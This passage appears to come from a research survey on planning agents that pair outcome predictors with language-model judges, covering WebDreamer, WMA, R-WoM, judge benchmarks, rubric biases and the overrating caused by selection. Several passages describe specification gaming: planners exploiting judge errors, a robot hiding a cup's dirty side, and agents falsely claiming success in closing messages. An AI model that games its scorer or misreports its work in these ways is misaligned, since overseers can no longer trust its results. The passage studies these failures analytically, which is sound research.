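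The property people most want is "the system does no harm", but there is no agreed formula for harm. People who know all the facts can disagree about whether a painful treatment, a lost job or a blunt remark harmed someone. Engineers could train a network to compute harm(person) from examples, but the verifier would then prove only that the network's output stays low in the world model's predictions. A harmful plan would pass if the network wrongly gave it a low score.

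The framework offers a partial answer because it allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so a system might have to satisfy several rival definitions of harm at once. A specification can also be narrow, and the world model needs only the detail that this specification and the system's use require. A rule that a robot must never press on a person with more than a stated force doesn't require a theory of harm, and it would have ruled out the 3,000-newton scratch. Such rules work well for dangers that people can list in advance, but help much less with others. A system that has to satisfy every proposed definition of harm may also be allowed to do almost nothing.

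The proposal also needs world models that a verifier can analyze, and two years later these were still largely an aspiration. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision in which an agent would improve its predictor while building a symbolic summary of it for the verifier to analyze. The paper points to encouraging results, including world models for which researchers can measure how far the summary departs from the original. Such measurements would help to show that "upright" in the summary matches the predictor's forecasts, but they wouldn't define harm.

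A proof about the model also doesn't cover errors outside the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, lists errors in observation, execution and feedback among the causes of unsafe decisions.

### Predictors whose variables are sentences

All these methods translate words into some other kind of variable. The translation would be unnecessary if the predictor's variables were already statements in language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system of this sort called Scientist AI. Its purpose is to explain the world and answer questions about it with probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues intend it as an alternative to AI agents. But if someone did put a planning wrapper around such a predictor, the objective could be

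> U = 1 if "The guest feels welcome" is true, and 0 otherwise.

The average score of a plan a is then P("The guest feels welcome" | a), the probability of the sentence given the plan. The robot's owner doesn't need a list of variable names, a detector for smiles or a threshold in degrees. The sentence "Someone is harmed" could replace the missing formula for harm in the same way. This is close to Armstrong's oracle, but with probabilities instead of plain answers.

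The predictor now interprets the goal, which it learned to do from text before the owner had any goal. Guests often write that they felt welcome because it would be rude not to, so a predictor trained simply to match the text could end up with a variable that means "the guest would say that she feels welcome". The planner might then choose to ask her in front of her host. As with the clean-looking cup, her saying so stops being good evidence that she feels welcome once a planner selects for it.

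A more careful design would treat the text as evidence. "Anna wrote that she felt welcome" would be an observation, and "Anna felt welcome" would be a latent variable that the predictor has to infer. The two can then have different probabilities. But the training data contain no direct record of Anna's feelings to check the latent variable against, so how closely it matches them depends on how well the predictor explains everything else she said and did.

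Vague words in a goal cause problems even when a predictor gets the facts right. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to "The guest feels welcome" for the guest whom the robot left alone with a book. That number could reflect uncertainty about how she feels, or uncertainty about whether a feeling it has predicted exactly counts as feeling welcome. More data about the guest could resolve the first uncertainty, but the second is about what her host means by "welcome". The planner receives the same 0.6 in both cases.

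## How do language-model judges score predicted outcomes during an agent's search?

In agents that browse websites and operate computers, a predictor describes what an action would do, and a judge scores that description against the user's request. The judge's prompt includes the request unchanged. A predictor whose variables are sentences could instead assign a probability to the goal sentence itself.

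### One step on a shopping site

At each step, the agent makes three kinds of call to a language model. The first lists candidate actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box. The second predicts what each action would change on the page, and the third scores each prediction. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, reads the page that actually appears, and repeats the process.

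*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, one of the first agents of this kind. Its judge decides whether the task has succeeded in each prediction and, if not, whether the agent is on the right track. Success scores 1, being on track scores 0.5 and anything else scores 0. WebDreamer predicts the result of each action several times, scores the predictions repeatedly, and averages the scores.

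Suppose a user asks for a blue kettle that costs less than $40 and arrives by Friday, and the browser shows search results for "kettle". In this invented example, the predictor describes the result of each action twice, and the judge scores each description twice. The table gives one of the two descriptions for each action.

| Candidate action | Predicted change | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
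| Click the blue kettle listed at $35 | The kettle's own page opens, with a delivery estimate and an "Add to Cart" button | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Click the "Under $40" filter | The list shrinks to kettles under $40, in several colours | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 |
| Click "Add to Cart" beside a red kettle at $32 | The number on the cart icon changes from 0 to 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.125 |

The agent clicks the blue kettle. In Gu and colleagues' own shopping example, the candidate actions are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8.

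The average estimates E[U(y) | a] in the planning rule. Repeated predictions stand for the possible outcomes, and repeated scorings even out the judge's inconsistency. But the scale makes being on track worth exactly half as much as success. Suppose the kettle's page shows no delivery date, and ordering at once succeeds in half of the predictions and fails in the rest. Ordering then averages 0.5. Clicking "Delivery information" also averages 0.5, because it is on track in every prediction. The two actions tie, even though a wrong order may be hard to cancel and a click does almost no harm.

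The score also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. WebDreamer's prompt includes a warning that the predictor may be wrong and an instruction to treat an unreasonable prediction as a probable failure. The score therefore combines how good an outcome would be with how plausible it is in the judge's assessment, whereas the planning rule keeps the two separate.

### The first web agents

In its main version, WebDreamer uses GPT-4o to propose actions, predict their outcomes and judge those outcomes. An extra call to the model removes irrelevant candidate actions before prediction starts. The predictor receives a screenshot and writes a short description of what the action would change. The judge receives the screenshot, the history of actions and the predicted changes.

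A month earlier, *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented a similar system, the WMA (world-model-augmented) web agent. It samples 20 actions from GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini and keeps the three most frequent. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters predicts the result of each action, and a second model of the same size scores the predicted result.

Chae and colleagues trained both Llama models, each for its own task. The predictor learned from about 14,000 recorded steps. They trained it to describe what an action changes on a page rather than to write out the whole new page, because the text of a page averages around 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and most of it stays the same after a click. To produce the descriptions for training, a program compared the page before and after each action and listed what had been added, deleted or updated, and a language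 model turned the list into prose.

The judge learned from recorded runs in which each action's score was its position divided by the run's length, so the third of ten actions scored 0.3. Like the learned distances that robot planners use, this score measures how far along the agent is, not how good the result is. An agent about to order the wrong kettle may score higher than one still comparing kettles.

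Both teams compared their agents with one that picks each action without lookahead and one that uses tree search on the site itself. The tree-search agent tries actions, looks at the pages they lead to, and goes back if another path looks better. Going back requires resetting the site, which researchers can do only on their own copies, because nobody can reset a real shop after placing an order.

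| Benchmark | Agent | No lookahead | Predicted outcomes | Search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks on copied sites | WebDreamer | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on real sites | WebDreamer | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on real sites | WebDreamer | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |
| WebArena, 812 tasks, mostly on copied sites | WMA | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

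Some of these gains rest on few tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, WebDreamer completed 26 tasks, compared with 21 for the agent without lookahead. The tree-search agent also had a higher baseline on WebArena, where it succeeded 15.0% of the time without search.

Predicting outcomes is much faster than searching on the site itself. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took 179 to 234 seconds per task depending on the site, compared with 749 to 972 for tree search and 68 to 88 without lookahead. WMA took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for tree search. Tree search also cost 6.8 times as much as WMA in model fees, which Chae and colleagues attribute to its use of images as well as text.

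WMA helped least on shopping tasks, the setting of the worked example above. With GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions, the success rate rose only from 18.8% to 19.3% on shopping tasks, compared with 11.6% to 22.3% on map tasks. Chae and colleagues suggest that product lists vary too much for the predictor to learn. They also added WMA to an existing agent on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks. Success rose from 15.3% to 25.4% on new tasks, but only from 9.5% to 10.1% in new domains. They describe this as strong generalization, which seems overstated for the new domains.

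### Forecasts or a second opinion?

Having a judge re-evaluate an agent's candidate actions might help even without forecasts of their outcomes. Gu and colleagues tested this on shopping tasks by removing the predictor from WebDreamer and letting the judge score the actions directly. This version did slightly better than an agent without lookahead but much worse than the full system, so most of WebDreamer's gain on those tasks came from the forecasts.

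They also changed the predictor while keeping GPT-4o as the scorer. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter model as the predictor, success fell to 17.2% on VisualWebArena and 19.2% on Mind2Web-Live, slightly below the agent without lookahead on both benchmarks. After they trained this model on 3.1 million recorded interactions with web pages, success rose to 21.9% and 24.0%, close to the results with GPT-4o as the predictor.

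Chae and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 200 WebArena tasks:

| Information that the judge receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The current page and the action, with no forecast | 18.0% |
| A forecast from GPT-4o-mini, not trained for prediction | 17.5% |
| A forecast of the whole page from a trained predictor | 14.5% |
| A description of the changes from a trained predictor | 22.0% |

A poor forecast can thus be worse than none, though the first two rows differ by a single task. Changing the judge made less difference. Across the whole benchmark, the agent succeeded 13.5% of the time with the trained judge and 12.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

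These comparisons show only that the two judges performed about equally well, not that either was nearly perfect. In a separate test, Chae and colleagues gave language models the page that each of ten candidate actions would lead to. GPT-4o picked the human annotator's action 73% of the time with this information and 53% of the time without it. So even with correct forecasts, it picked a different action in about a quarter of cases, though some of those actions may also have worked.

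### Longer rollouts and comparative scores

WebDreamer did worse when it looked two or three steps ahead than when it looked one step ahead, even though looking further should help an agent avoid dead ends. To continue a rollout, a language model has to imagine the next action as well as its result. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to imagine actions that would help with the task even if the predicted page didn't offer them. All the rollouts then looked fairly promising, so the judge had little basis for choosing among them.

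In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested prediction and judgement separately to find the models' weak point. Three language models chose the real next page over a similar one from the same run in 77% to 86% of cases. Given two stretches of real runs, they chose the one from the successful run in 84% to 87% of cases. But only 50% to 65% of the complete task plans they wrote agreed with the software's documentation. Adding a relevant tutorial to the prompt raised this to between 85% and 95%.

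That suggests the models mainly lacked knowledge of particular programs. (The first result also conflicts with an earlier one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% here but little better than chance in Chae and colleagues' version of the test, so the set-up evidently matters.)

Their system, R-WoM, therefore retrieves tutorials before it predicts. It rewrites the user's request as a clearer search query, finds passages in a collection of more than 30,000, and uses a language model to sort them by relevance. For each candidate action, the predictor writes a rollout of several steps in a single call, with the tutorials in its prompt. The judge also receives the tutorials, and ranks the rollouts against each other instead of scoring each separately.

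Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM on 87 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, chosen because tutorials for them exist. The adaptive version in the table saves computation by running the predictor only when the candidate actions differ meaningfully.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Input tokens with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 29.4% | 48.2% | 59.1% | 29 million |
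| WebDreamer | 31.2% | 49.7% | 62.1% | 205 million |
| R-WoM | 39.1% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 69 million |
| R-WoM, adaptive | 37.8% | 55.2% | 66.4% | 32 million |

In the table, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Sonnet 4.5 doubled the success rate without any lookahead, a larger gain than any of these methods produced. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model either, so the 2024 web success rates of WebDreamer and WMA indicate little about current agents. Lookahead still helped the stronger models, though WebDreamer used seven times as many input tokens to gain three points.

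On OSWorld tasks without official tutorials, Mei and colleagues automatically generated substitutes from recordings of other tasks. R-WoM then gained about 3.5 points with each of the three models. WebDreamer lost 1.4 points with the two older models and gained half a point with Sonnet 4.5.

Ranking outcomes accounts for about a third of R-WoM's advantage over WebDreamer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R-WoM had a success rate of 39.1%, compared with 31.2% for WebDreamer. When R-WoM's judge used WebDreamer's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 instead of a ranking, its success rate fell to 36.5%. The tutorials probably explain much of the remaining difference, but both the predictor and the judge receive them, and no experiment gives them to only one of the two.

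Ranking can separate candidates that are all on track and would otherwise tie at 0.5. But it gives up the average over outcomes. R-WoM writes one rollout per action, so an action that usually fails can rank first if its only rollout happens to show success. A ranking also doesn't show how much worse the second choice is, which the agent would need to know to weigh a small chance of a serious mistake.

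### Fine-tuning or retrieval

R-WoM retrieves tutorials written for people, and WMA trains its predictor on recorded interactions. A predictor can also retrieve recorded interactions instead of training on them. *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of retrieval with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in five text environments, including a simulated shop, household tasks and negotiations.

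A language model that is never retrained proposes five actions, a predictor describes what each would lead to, and the same language model scores the predicted results from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the agent has moved away from the goal, 3 means no real progress, and 10 means excellent progress or success. The predictor has three versions. The fine-tuned version is trained on recorded steps from the environment. The retrieval version is not fine-tuned but receives the five most similar recorded steps in its prompt. The hybrid is fine-tuned with such examples in its prompt.

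The table gives results from WebShop, the simulated shop, where the reward depends on how well the purchased item matches the request. Ashok and colleagues divide each reward by what the same agent earns with a perfect predictor, so a score of 1 means better forecasts wouldn't help.

| Predictor | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent picks an action directly | 0.04 | 0.90 |
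| Untrained, without examples | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Retrieval | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Hybrid | 0.65 | 0.99 |

A good predictor greatly improves the weaker model's shopping performance. The stronger model shops nearly as well without one, but an untrained predictor reduces its reward by a third.

Fine-tuning beat retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. Retrieval did best in a word game where players hint at a secret word without revealing it to an impostor. Retrieval also needed less data. In two environments, it came close to its best performance with only 40 recorded steps, whereas fine-tuning needed at least 80 to begin to work well and kept improving with more. In nine combinations, an agent with no predictor, or with one that was only prompted, beat fine-tuning, retrieval or both. The hybrid came first in 17 of the 20 combinations and reached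 on average 77% of the reward available with perfect forecasts, compared with 60% for the next-best method.

Because the same model proposes and scores candidates in every row that has a predictor, the differences among those rows come from the forecasts. This doesn't apply to the first row, where the agent has no predictor and so doesn't score its candidates. The scaling also hides the judge's errors. A judge that scores correct forecasts wrongly lowers the reward with a perfect predictor too, so the agent can get a scaled reward of 1 and still buy the wrong kettle.

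More accurate forecasts weren't always more useful. In text adventures and negotiations, the retrieval predictor's descriptions were on average closer to what happened, but the agent did better with the fine-tuned predictor. A language model measured the accuracy, so its errors could partly explain this result. But an agent mainly needs accuracy about the details that distinguish one candidate from another, and an overall accuracy score gives those details no special weight.

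Their judge's prompt also differs from WebDreamer's in describing each predicted change as something that has already happened, so the judge gets no cue to check whether a forecast is plausible. Neither paper compares the two wordings.

### What the description leaves out

A user can specify almost any goal by describing it in the judge's prompt. In one of Ashok and colleagues' negotiations, the agent tries to borrow $40 from a friend who is secretly saving for a large purchase. The predictor writes the friend's likely reply, and the judge scores how much that reply helps the agent get the loan. It would be very hard to write the same goal as a formula over the words of a conversation.

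But the judge can't account for anything the predictor leaves out. For example, a checkout page might have a ticked box that starts a monthly subscription. If the predictor doesn't mention the box, the judge can't penalize the subscription, even if the user explicitly asked not to start one.

Omissions like these are common. Chae and colleagues used a language model to check how many sentences in a correct description had their information covered by the predicted one. Their trained predictor covered 43% of the sentences, and GPT-4o covered 34%.

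Predictions can also include made-up details. In a sample of 50 faulty predictions from WMA, 42% described things that weren't on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of the page worked, and 24% were correct but too general to be useful. For example, "the page will show details of the kettle" fits every kettle in the shop. Predicting that the kettle will arrive on Thursday is more useful, but unless the predictor has information about the shop's stock, the date is a guess that the judge can't check independently.

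One remedy is to include the user's request in the predictor's prompt so that the prediction covers the relevant details. WMA and R-WoM do this, while the predictor prompts in WebDreamer and in Ashok and colleagues' study leave the request out. However, a predictor given the goal may describe success because the user wants it, much as 1X's video model generates robots already attempting the requested task. Including the request also makes predictions harder to reuse, because a description written for a user who cares about price may not mention the colour.

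Another remedy is to predict more of the page. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictors that output text, reports that predicting the complete next state works well in compact environments, with about 99% accuracy for single steps in some household and science games. On web pages, most systems still predict only the changes. Descriptions of changes take little compute and work well for one step, but they deteriorate faster than forecasts in the page's own code as rollouts get longer. The survey also notes that free-form language does little to enforce consistency or completeness. A predictor that fills in a fixed record would at least have to enter something under "delivery date", but someone would have to choose the fields before knowing the user's goal.

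### Judges of generated video

A vision-language model can similarly score a forecast that is a video. In *Video Language Planning* (2023), Du, Yang and colleagues used one such model to propose short instructions for a robot, and a video generator predicted the outcome of each. Another vision-language model estimated from the resulting image how many steps remained before the robot reached the goal. A tree search then extended the videos with the fewest estimated steps remaining.

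The search could exploit errors in the videos. If an object jumped to its destination between two frames, the estimate improved sharply and the search favoured that video. Du and colleagues therefore discarded any video that improved the estimate by more than a set amount. This rule catches sudden jumps, but it could also reject an unusually good plan, and it misses small errors that add up over several steps.

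*World-in-World* (2025) compared many video generators within a common planning procedure. Success depended more on whether the video followed the proposed action than on how realistic it looked. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better general-purpose generator. Giving the planner more computation also raised success rates. These comparisons mostly concern the predictor. The more recent *World Action Planner* uses a judge to rank predicted futures, as R-WoM does for text.

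A predicted video frame may show a cup with its base over the edge of a table, but this helps the robot only if the judge detects it and treats it as important. A text predictor selects which details to report, but video leaves most of that selection to the judge, so a planner that uses video depends even more on its judge's visual perception.

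## Do language-model judges measure the goal they are given?

A planner that uses a judge optimizes for the judge's scores, which may not reflect the goal in the prompt. The simplest check is to show the judge an agent's past attempt at a task, ask whether the agent succeeded, and compare the answer with a person's. This is easier than judging a forecast because the judge sees what happened.

### Agreement with people

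*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 recorded runs of web agents on 351 tasks, from shopping to updating schedules in office software. Experts marked whether the agent succeeded in each run and whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

The main measure for the 12 judges was precision, the share of the runs a judge accepts that actually succeeded. The best judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed.

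Many of the judges' errors came from believing the agent. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and said it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the cart, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. A judge inside a planner is more likely to make this kind of error because it has only the predictor's description of a page that doesn't exist yet.

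Judges did far worse at detecting side effects. Lù and colleagues tried four versions of a judge based on GPT-4o mini, and experts found side effects in only about 7% of the runs that each version flagged. The version that received only a screenshot also missed about two-thirds of the side effects the experts found. A user who wants to buy a kettle without a subscription needs a judge that detects side effects reliably.

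In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a more careful judge called WebJudge. It lists the requirements in the user's request, selects the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's closing message, which often describes things that didn't happen. They compared WebJudge's verdicts with human labels for six agents on 300 tasks on real websites, and also ran it on Lù and colleagues' recordings.

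| Evaluator | Agreement with people, Xue and colleagues' tasks | Precision, Lù and colleagues' recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation, an earlier judge, with GPT-4o | 79.4% | 67.6% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| WebJudge with a small model trained to pick screenshots | 87.0% | 75.7% |
| Hand-written rules for each task | not tested | 83.8% |

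When most runs fail, a judge can have a high agreement rate without being able to tell success from failure. Four of the six agents succeeded about 30% of the time, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people on about 70% of their runs. Xue and colleagues tested AgentTrek's judge on three of these four agents, and its agreement averaged 66.9%. WebJudge clearly does better than rejecting everything, but its high precision with o4-mini comes partly from strictness. On one set of tasks, it accepted 33.3% of the runs by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the experts accepted 55.1%.

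*StructAgent* (2026) reports a similar agreement rate for a WebJudge-type judge with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs (86.0%), wrongly accepting 7 and wrongly rejecting 14. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower, so we can't tell from this result whether judges have improved since 2025. The rate is not far below the 89.3% agreement between Lù and colleagues' experts, though the runs were different.

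These figures don't measure how well a planner would choose using the judge. A judge that overrated every candidate by the same amount would still lead the planner to the right choice, but judges overrate some candidates more than others. On the WebArena tasks in Lù and colleagues' recordings, the GPT-4o judge estimated one agent's success rate at 52.6% and another's at 50.0%, while the experts' figures were 33.3% and 42.3%, so the judge ranked the worse agent first.

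Precision also depends on the share of candidates that succeed. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful outcomes and 20% of failures. If 40% of the outcomes succeed, its precision is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. If only 10% succeed, as might happen on a hard task, its precision is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so most of the plans it accepts would fail.

### The prompt's standard or the judge's own

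A language-model judge can agree with people on ordinary tasks because its default preferences resemble theirs. It might then give similar scores whatever goal the prompt states. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) calls a preference explicit if it comes from the judge's instructions and implicit if the judge already had it.

They asked judges to compare chatbot answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and to give an overall verdict. Across the chatbots, the style score's correlation with the overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They then altered one chatbot's answers in a single respect and measured how much of its overall score it lost.

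| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible, with the same facts | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The prompt listed the criteria but not their weights, so the judge had to choose its own and didn't violate the prompt by doing so. But few people who wanted correct answers would choose the weights it used. An evaluator's prompt nearly always leaves weights open. For example, "a blue kettle under $40 by Friday" leaves open how to weigh the three conditions if no kettle meets them all.

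Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much a prompt's instructions affect a model's agreement with human ratings. They had several models score texts from eight human-rated datasets on 34 criteria, such as fluency and logic. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and the human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked only for "quality" and 0.468 when it named the criterion. Adding a definition of the criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5 raised the correlation only to 0.469.

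Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model, and computing it requires no prompt. For criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated better with human ratings (0.51) than a prompted judge's scores did (0.44).

These results have a harmless explanation if the raters used "fluency" in its usual sense, because a model that already knew the word would gain nothing from a definition. The rubrics helped more on two sets of stories with less usual criteria, such as surprise, where the average correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and from 0.27 to 0.34. To test whether a judge follows a standard, researchers have to give it one that differs from its own. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had done something close to this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, using 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer followed the instruction, while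 the other didn't but could look better, for instance because its tone was more engaging. Even the best judges had substantial room for improvement.

### Reversing the standard

All these judges are now old, but recent experiments still find that scores depend on more than the meaning of the rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the description of each level, so if 5 used to mean "fully correct", 1 now did. Once the scores are converted back, a judge that follows the descriptions should match its earlier scores as closely as it does when it repeats the original test. In 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversal never improved the match, and it affected every judge, though by different amounts.

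A language-model judge may score less reliably if its prompt assigns the lowest number to the best outcome, which matters for planners that minimize their objective.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric's text, without access to the answer. Some predictability is expected because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The paper doesn't claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

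Reversing the goal itself, and not only the numbers on the scale, could measure how strongly a judge prefers one outcome whatever the prompt asks for. In a simple model, the judge's score is the sum of u, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the outcome meets the stated goal, and b, the judge's own preference for that outcome. The scores for a goal and for its exact opposite are then

> s = u + b and s′ = (1 − u) + b,

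so b = (s + s′ − 1)/2. Suppose a theatre needs a cup that looks dirty on stage. If a judge gives a spotless cup 0.9 for "the cup looks clean" and 0.3 for "the cup looks dirty", b is 0.1. A judge with b equal to 0 for every outcome would favour neither goal.

None of the experiments described here tests judges on goals that their safety training discourages. A playwright might want the most hurtful of ten lines for a villain, and a company testing its own security might want the most convincing of ten fraudulent emails. A safety-trained judge could refuse to score them, give them all low scores, or rank them by how mild they are. The 96% loss for sarcasm shows how strong a default preference can be, but nobody had told that judge that the user wanted sarcasm. A direct test would have the same judge score the same outcomes under welcome and unwelcome goals, then compare its accuracy against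 human rankings for each goal. Without such results, there is little evidence that one judge serves all goals equally well.

### Choosing the highest score

A judge that is right on average still overrates the action its planner chooses. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the judge's error on each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner takes the action with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest error. The judge therefore overrates the chosen action by the largest of ten draws, which averages 1.54. With 100 actions, the average is 2.51.

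Real candidates differ in quality, so the highest score is usually due partly to merit and partly to error. Let the true qualities have standard deviation σ_q and the errors σ_e, both with bell curves, and let mₙ be the average largest value among n standard draws (1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100). The scores then have standard deviation √(σ_q² + σ_e²), so the winner's score is on average mₙ times that far above the mean. Of any score's distance from the mean, an average share of σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²) is real. Therefore

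> real gain = mₙ σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²),
>
> overrating = mₙ σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²),

where the gain is relative to an average candidate. With σ_q equal to 1, this gives:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of the judge's errors | Real gain | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.49 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

A judge could therefore be unbiased for every goal and still work better for some goals than for others. If its errors are three times as large for an unusual goal as for a common one, the planner gains less than half as much from the same ten candidates.

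In this model, more candidates always bring some real gain. But if the judge makes rare, large errors, adding candidates can do harm. Suppose one candidate in 100 leads to a page that falsely announces success, and the judge gives that page its top score. The chance of including at least one such candidate is about 10% with ten candidates and 63% with 100. The robot that hid the dirty side of a cup had found a candidate like this.

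### Predicted and realised gains in Diplomacy

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of selection in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect together, so the result of a move depends heavily on what the other six players do.

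In each round of movement, the agent drew up several candidate sets of orders. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 320,000 recorded transitions, predicted the board that would follow from each set. The agent chose the set whose predicted board scored highest, with 1 point for each supply centre it would own and 0.1 for each surviving unit. A program that applies the game's rules exactly then computed the real result.

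When the predictor received only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain of the chosen candidate grew as the number of candidates rose to 32, but the realised gain did not. When the predictor also received the other players' orders, more candidates helped, and with ten candidates the agent did nearly as well as an agent that scored its candidates with the exact rules.

This experiment used no judge. A fixed formula calculates the score from the board without error, so the overrating comes from the predictor. The formula may be a poor measure of a player's long-term prospects, but that would not create a gap between predicted and realised gains, since Ni and colleagues measured both in supply centres.

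Another of their tests suggests how the predictor goes wrong. They changed the agent's orders in ways that left the next board the same. When two fine-tuned models weren't shown the other players' orders, they still predicted a different board in 52% and 60% of these cases. When they were shown those orders, the rates fell to 33% and 29%. A predictor that has to guess the opponents' orders may guess differently for each candidate, and the planner then picks the candidate for which the predictor's guess was most favorable. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a distribution over the other players' actions, which is closer to what the planning rule requires.

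The predictor was also too optimistic when the agent didn't choose among candidates. Ni and colleagues let an agent with a fixed policy play ten rounds inside a predictor that received only the agent's orders, and counted a game as a success if the agent kept at least its original number of centres. The agent succeeded in 82.8% of games inside the predictor, but in only 65.0% when it played the real game. When they replayed the orders from the predicted games in the real one, the success rate was 41.2%, partly because the agent had written those orders for boards that never occurred.

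If a language-model judge replaced the formula, its errors would add to the predictor's. If the errors are independent, their variances add. Two errors with standard deviation 1 then combine into an error with standard deviation 1.41, and the highest-scoring of ten equally good actions gets a score that is 2.18 too high on average. The errors may not be independent when one language model both predicts and judges, as in WebDreamer, because the same mistake about how a site works could affect both the forecast and the score. Researchers can measure the judge's share of the error by giving it the real outcomes of all the candidate actions, as Chae and colleagues did with web pages.

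### Several judges, calibration and fewer candidates

Averaging several judges' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and any two judges' errors on the same candidate have a correlation of 0.5. The error in the average of four judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.79, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.71. Among ten equally good candidates, using four judges instead of one would reduce the average overrating of the top-scoring candidate from 1.54 to 1.22.

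How much error judges share seems to depend on the goal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared groups of language-model judges with human raters. On how well an answer did its task, two judges were enough to pass the human reference level. On two rubrics that were more subjective, no attainable group reached that level, and neither did extrapolations to larger groups. The comparison favoured the models, since it set the average of five judges against a single human rater. If the judges all depart from human opinion in the same direction, their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right.

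Calibration uses real outcomes to convert scores into realistic estimates. In the table above, when qualities and errors have the same spread, the best correction halves each score's distance from the average. This removes the overrating but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner still picks the same action. The corrected score helps the planner decide whether that action is worth taking, or whether to ask the user first. A correction changes the ranking only if it treats candidates differently, for example by discounting forecasts that depend on guesses about other people.

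An engineer may have to repeat the work whenever a new model replaces the old judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), using 14,882 judge calls, found that three things can change independently: the general level of the scores, how the judge treats particular criteria, and how finely it separates good outcomes from bad ones. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient overall, recalibration is enough. If it ranks outcomes differently, the engineer has to score them again, and if it can no longer tell them apart, its scores are unusable.

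Considering fewer candidates needs no extra computation and limits the overrating, but it also gives up real gains when the scores are good. In Diplomacy, extra candidates were useful with the other players' orders but nearly worthless without them. Similarly, in the table, going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 0.68 to the real gain with the more accurate judge and 0.31 with the less accurate one. An engineer can choose a sensible number by plotting predicted and realised gains against the number of candidates, as Ni and colleagues did, and stopping where the realised gain levels off.

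### Checking by execution

A program can sometimes check the result directly, for example by looking for the order in a shop's database. In Lù and colleagues' tests, hand-written rules of this sort had a precision of 83.8%, well above that of any of the 12 judges. But they recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge. One rule rejected a full sentence that contained the expected answer, "Acadia National Park". On WebArena, the rules also ranked a weaker agent first, the same one that the GPT-4o judge did.

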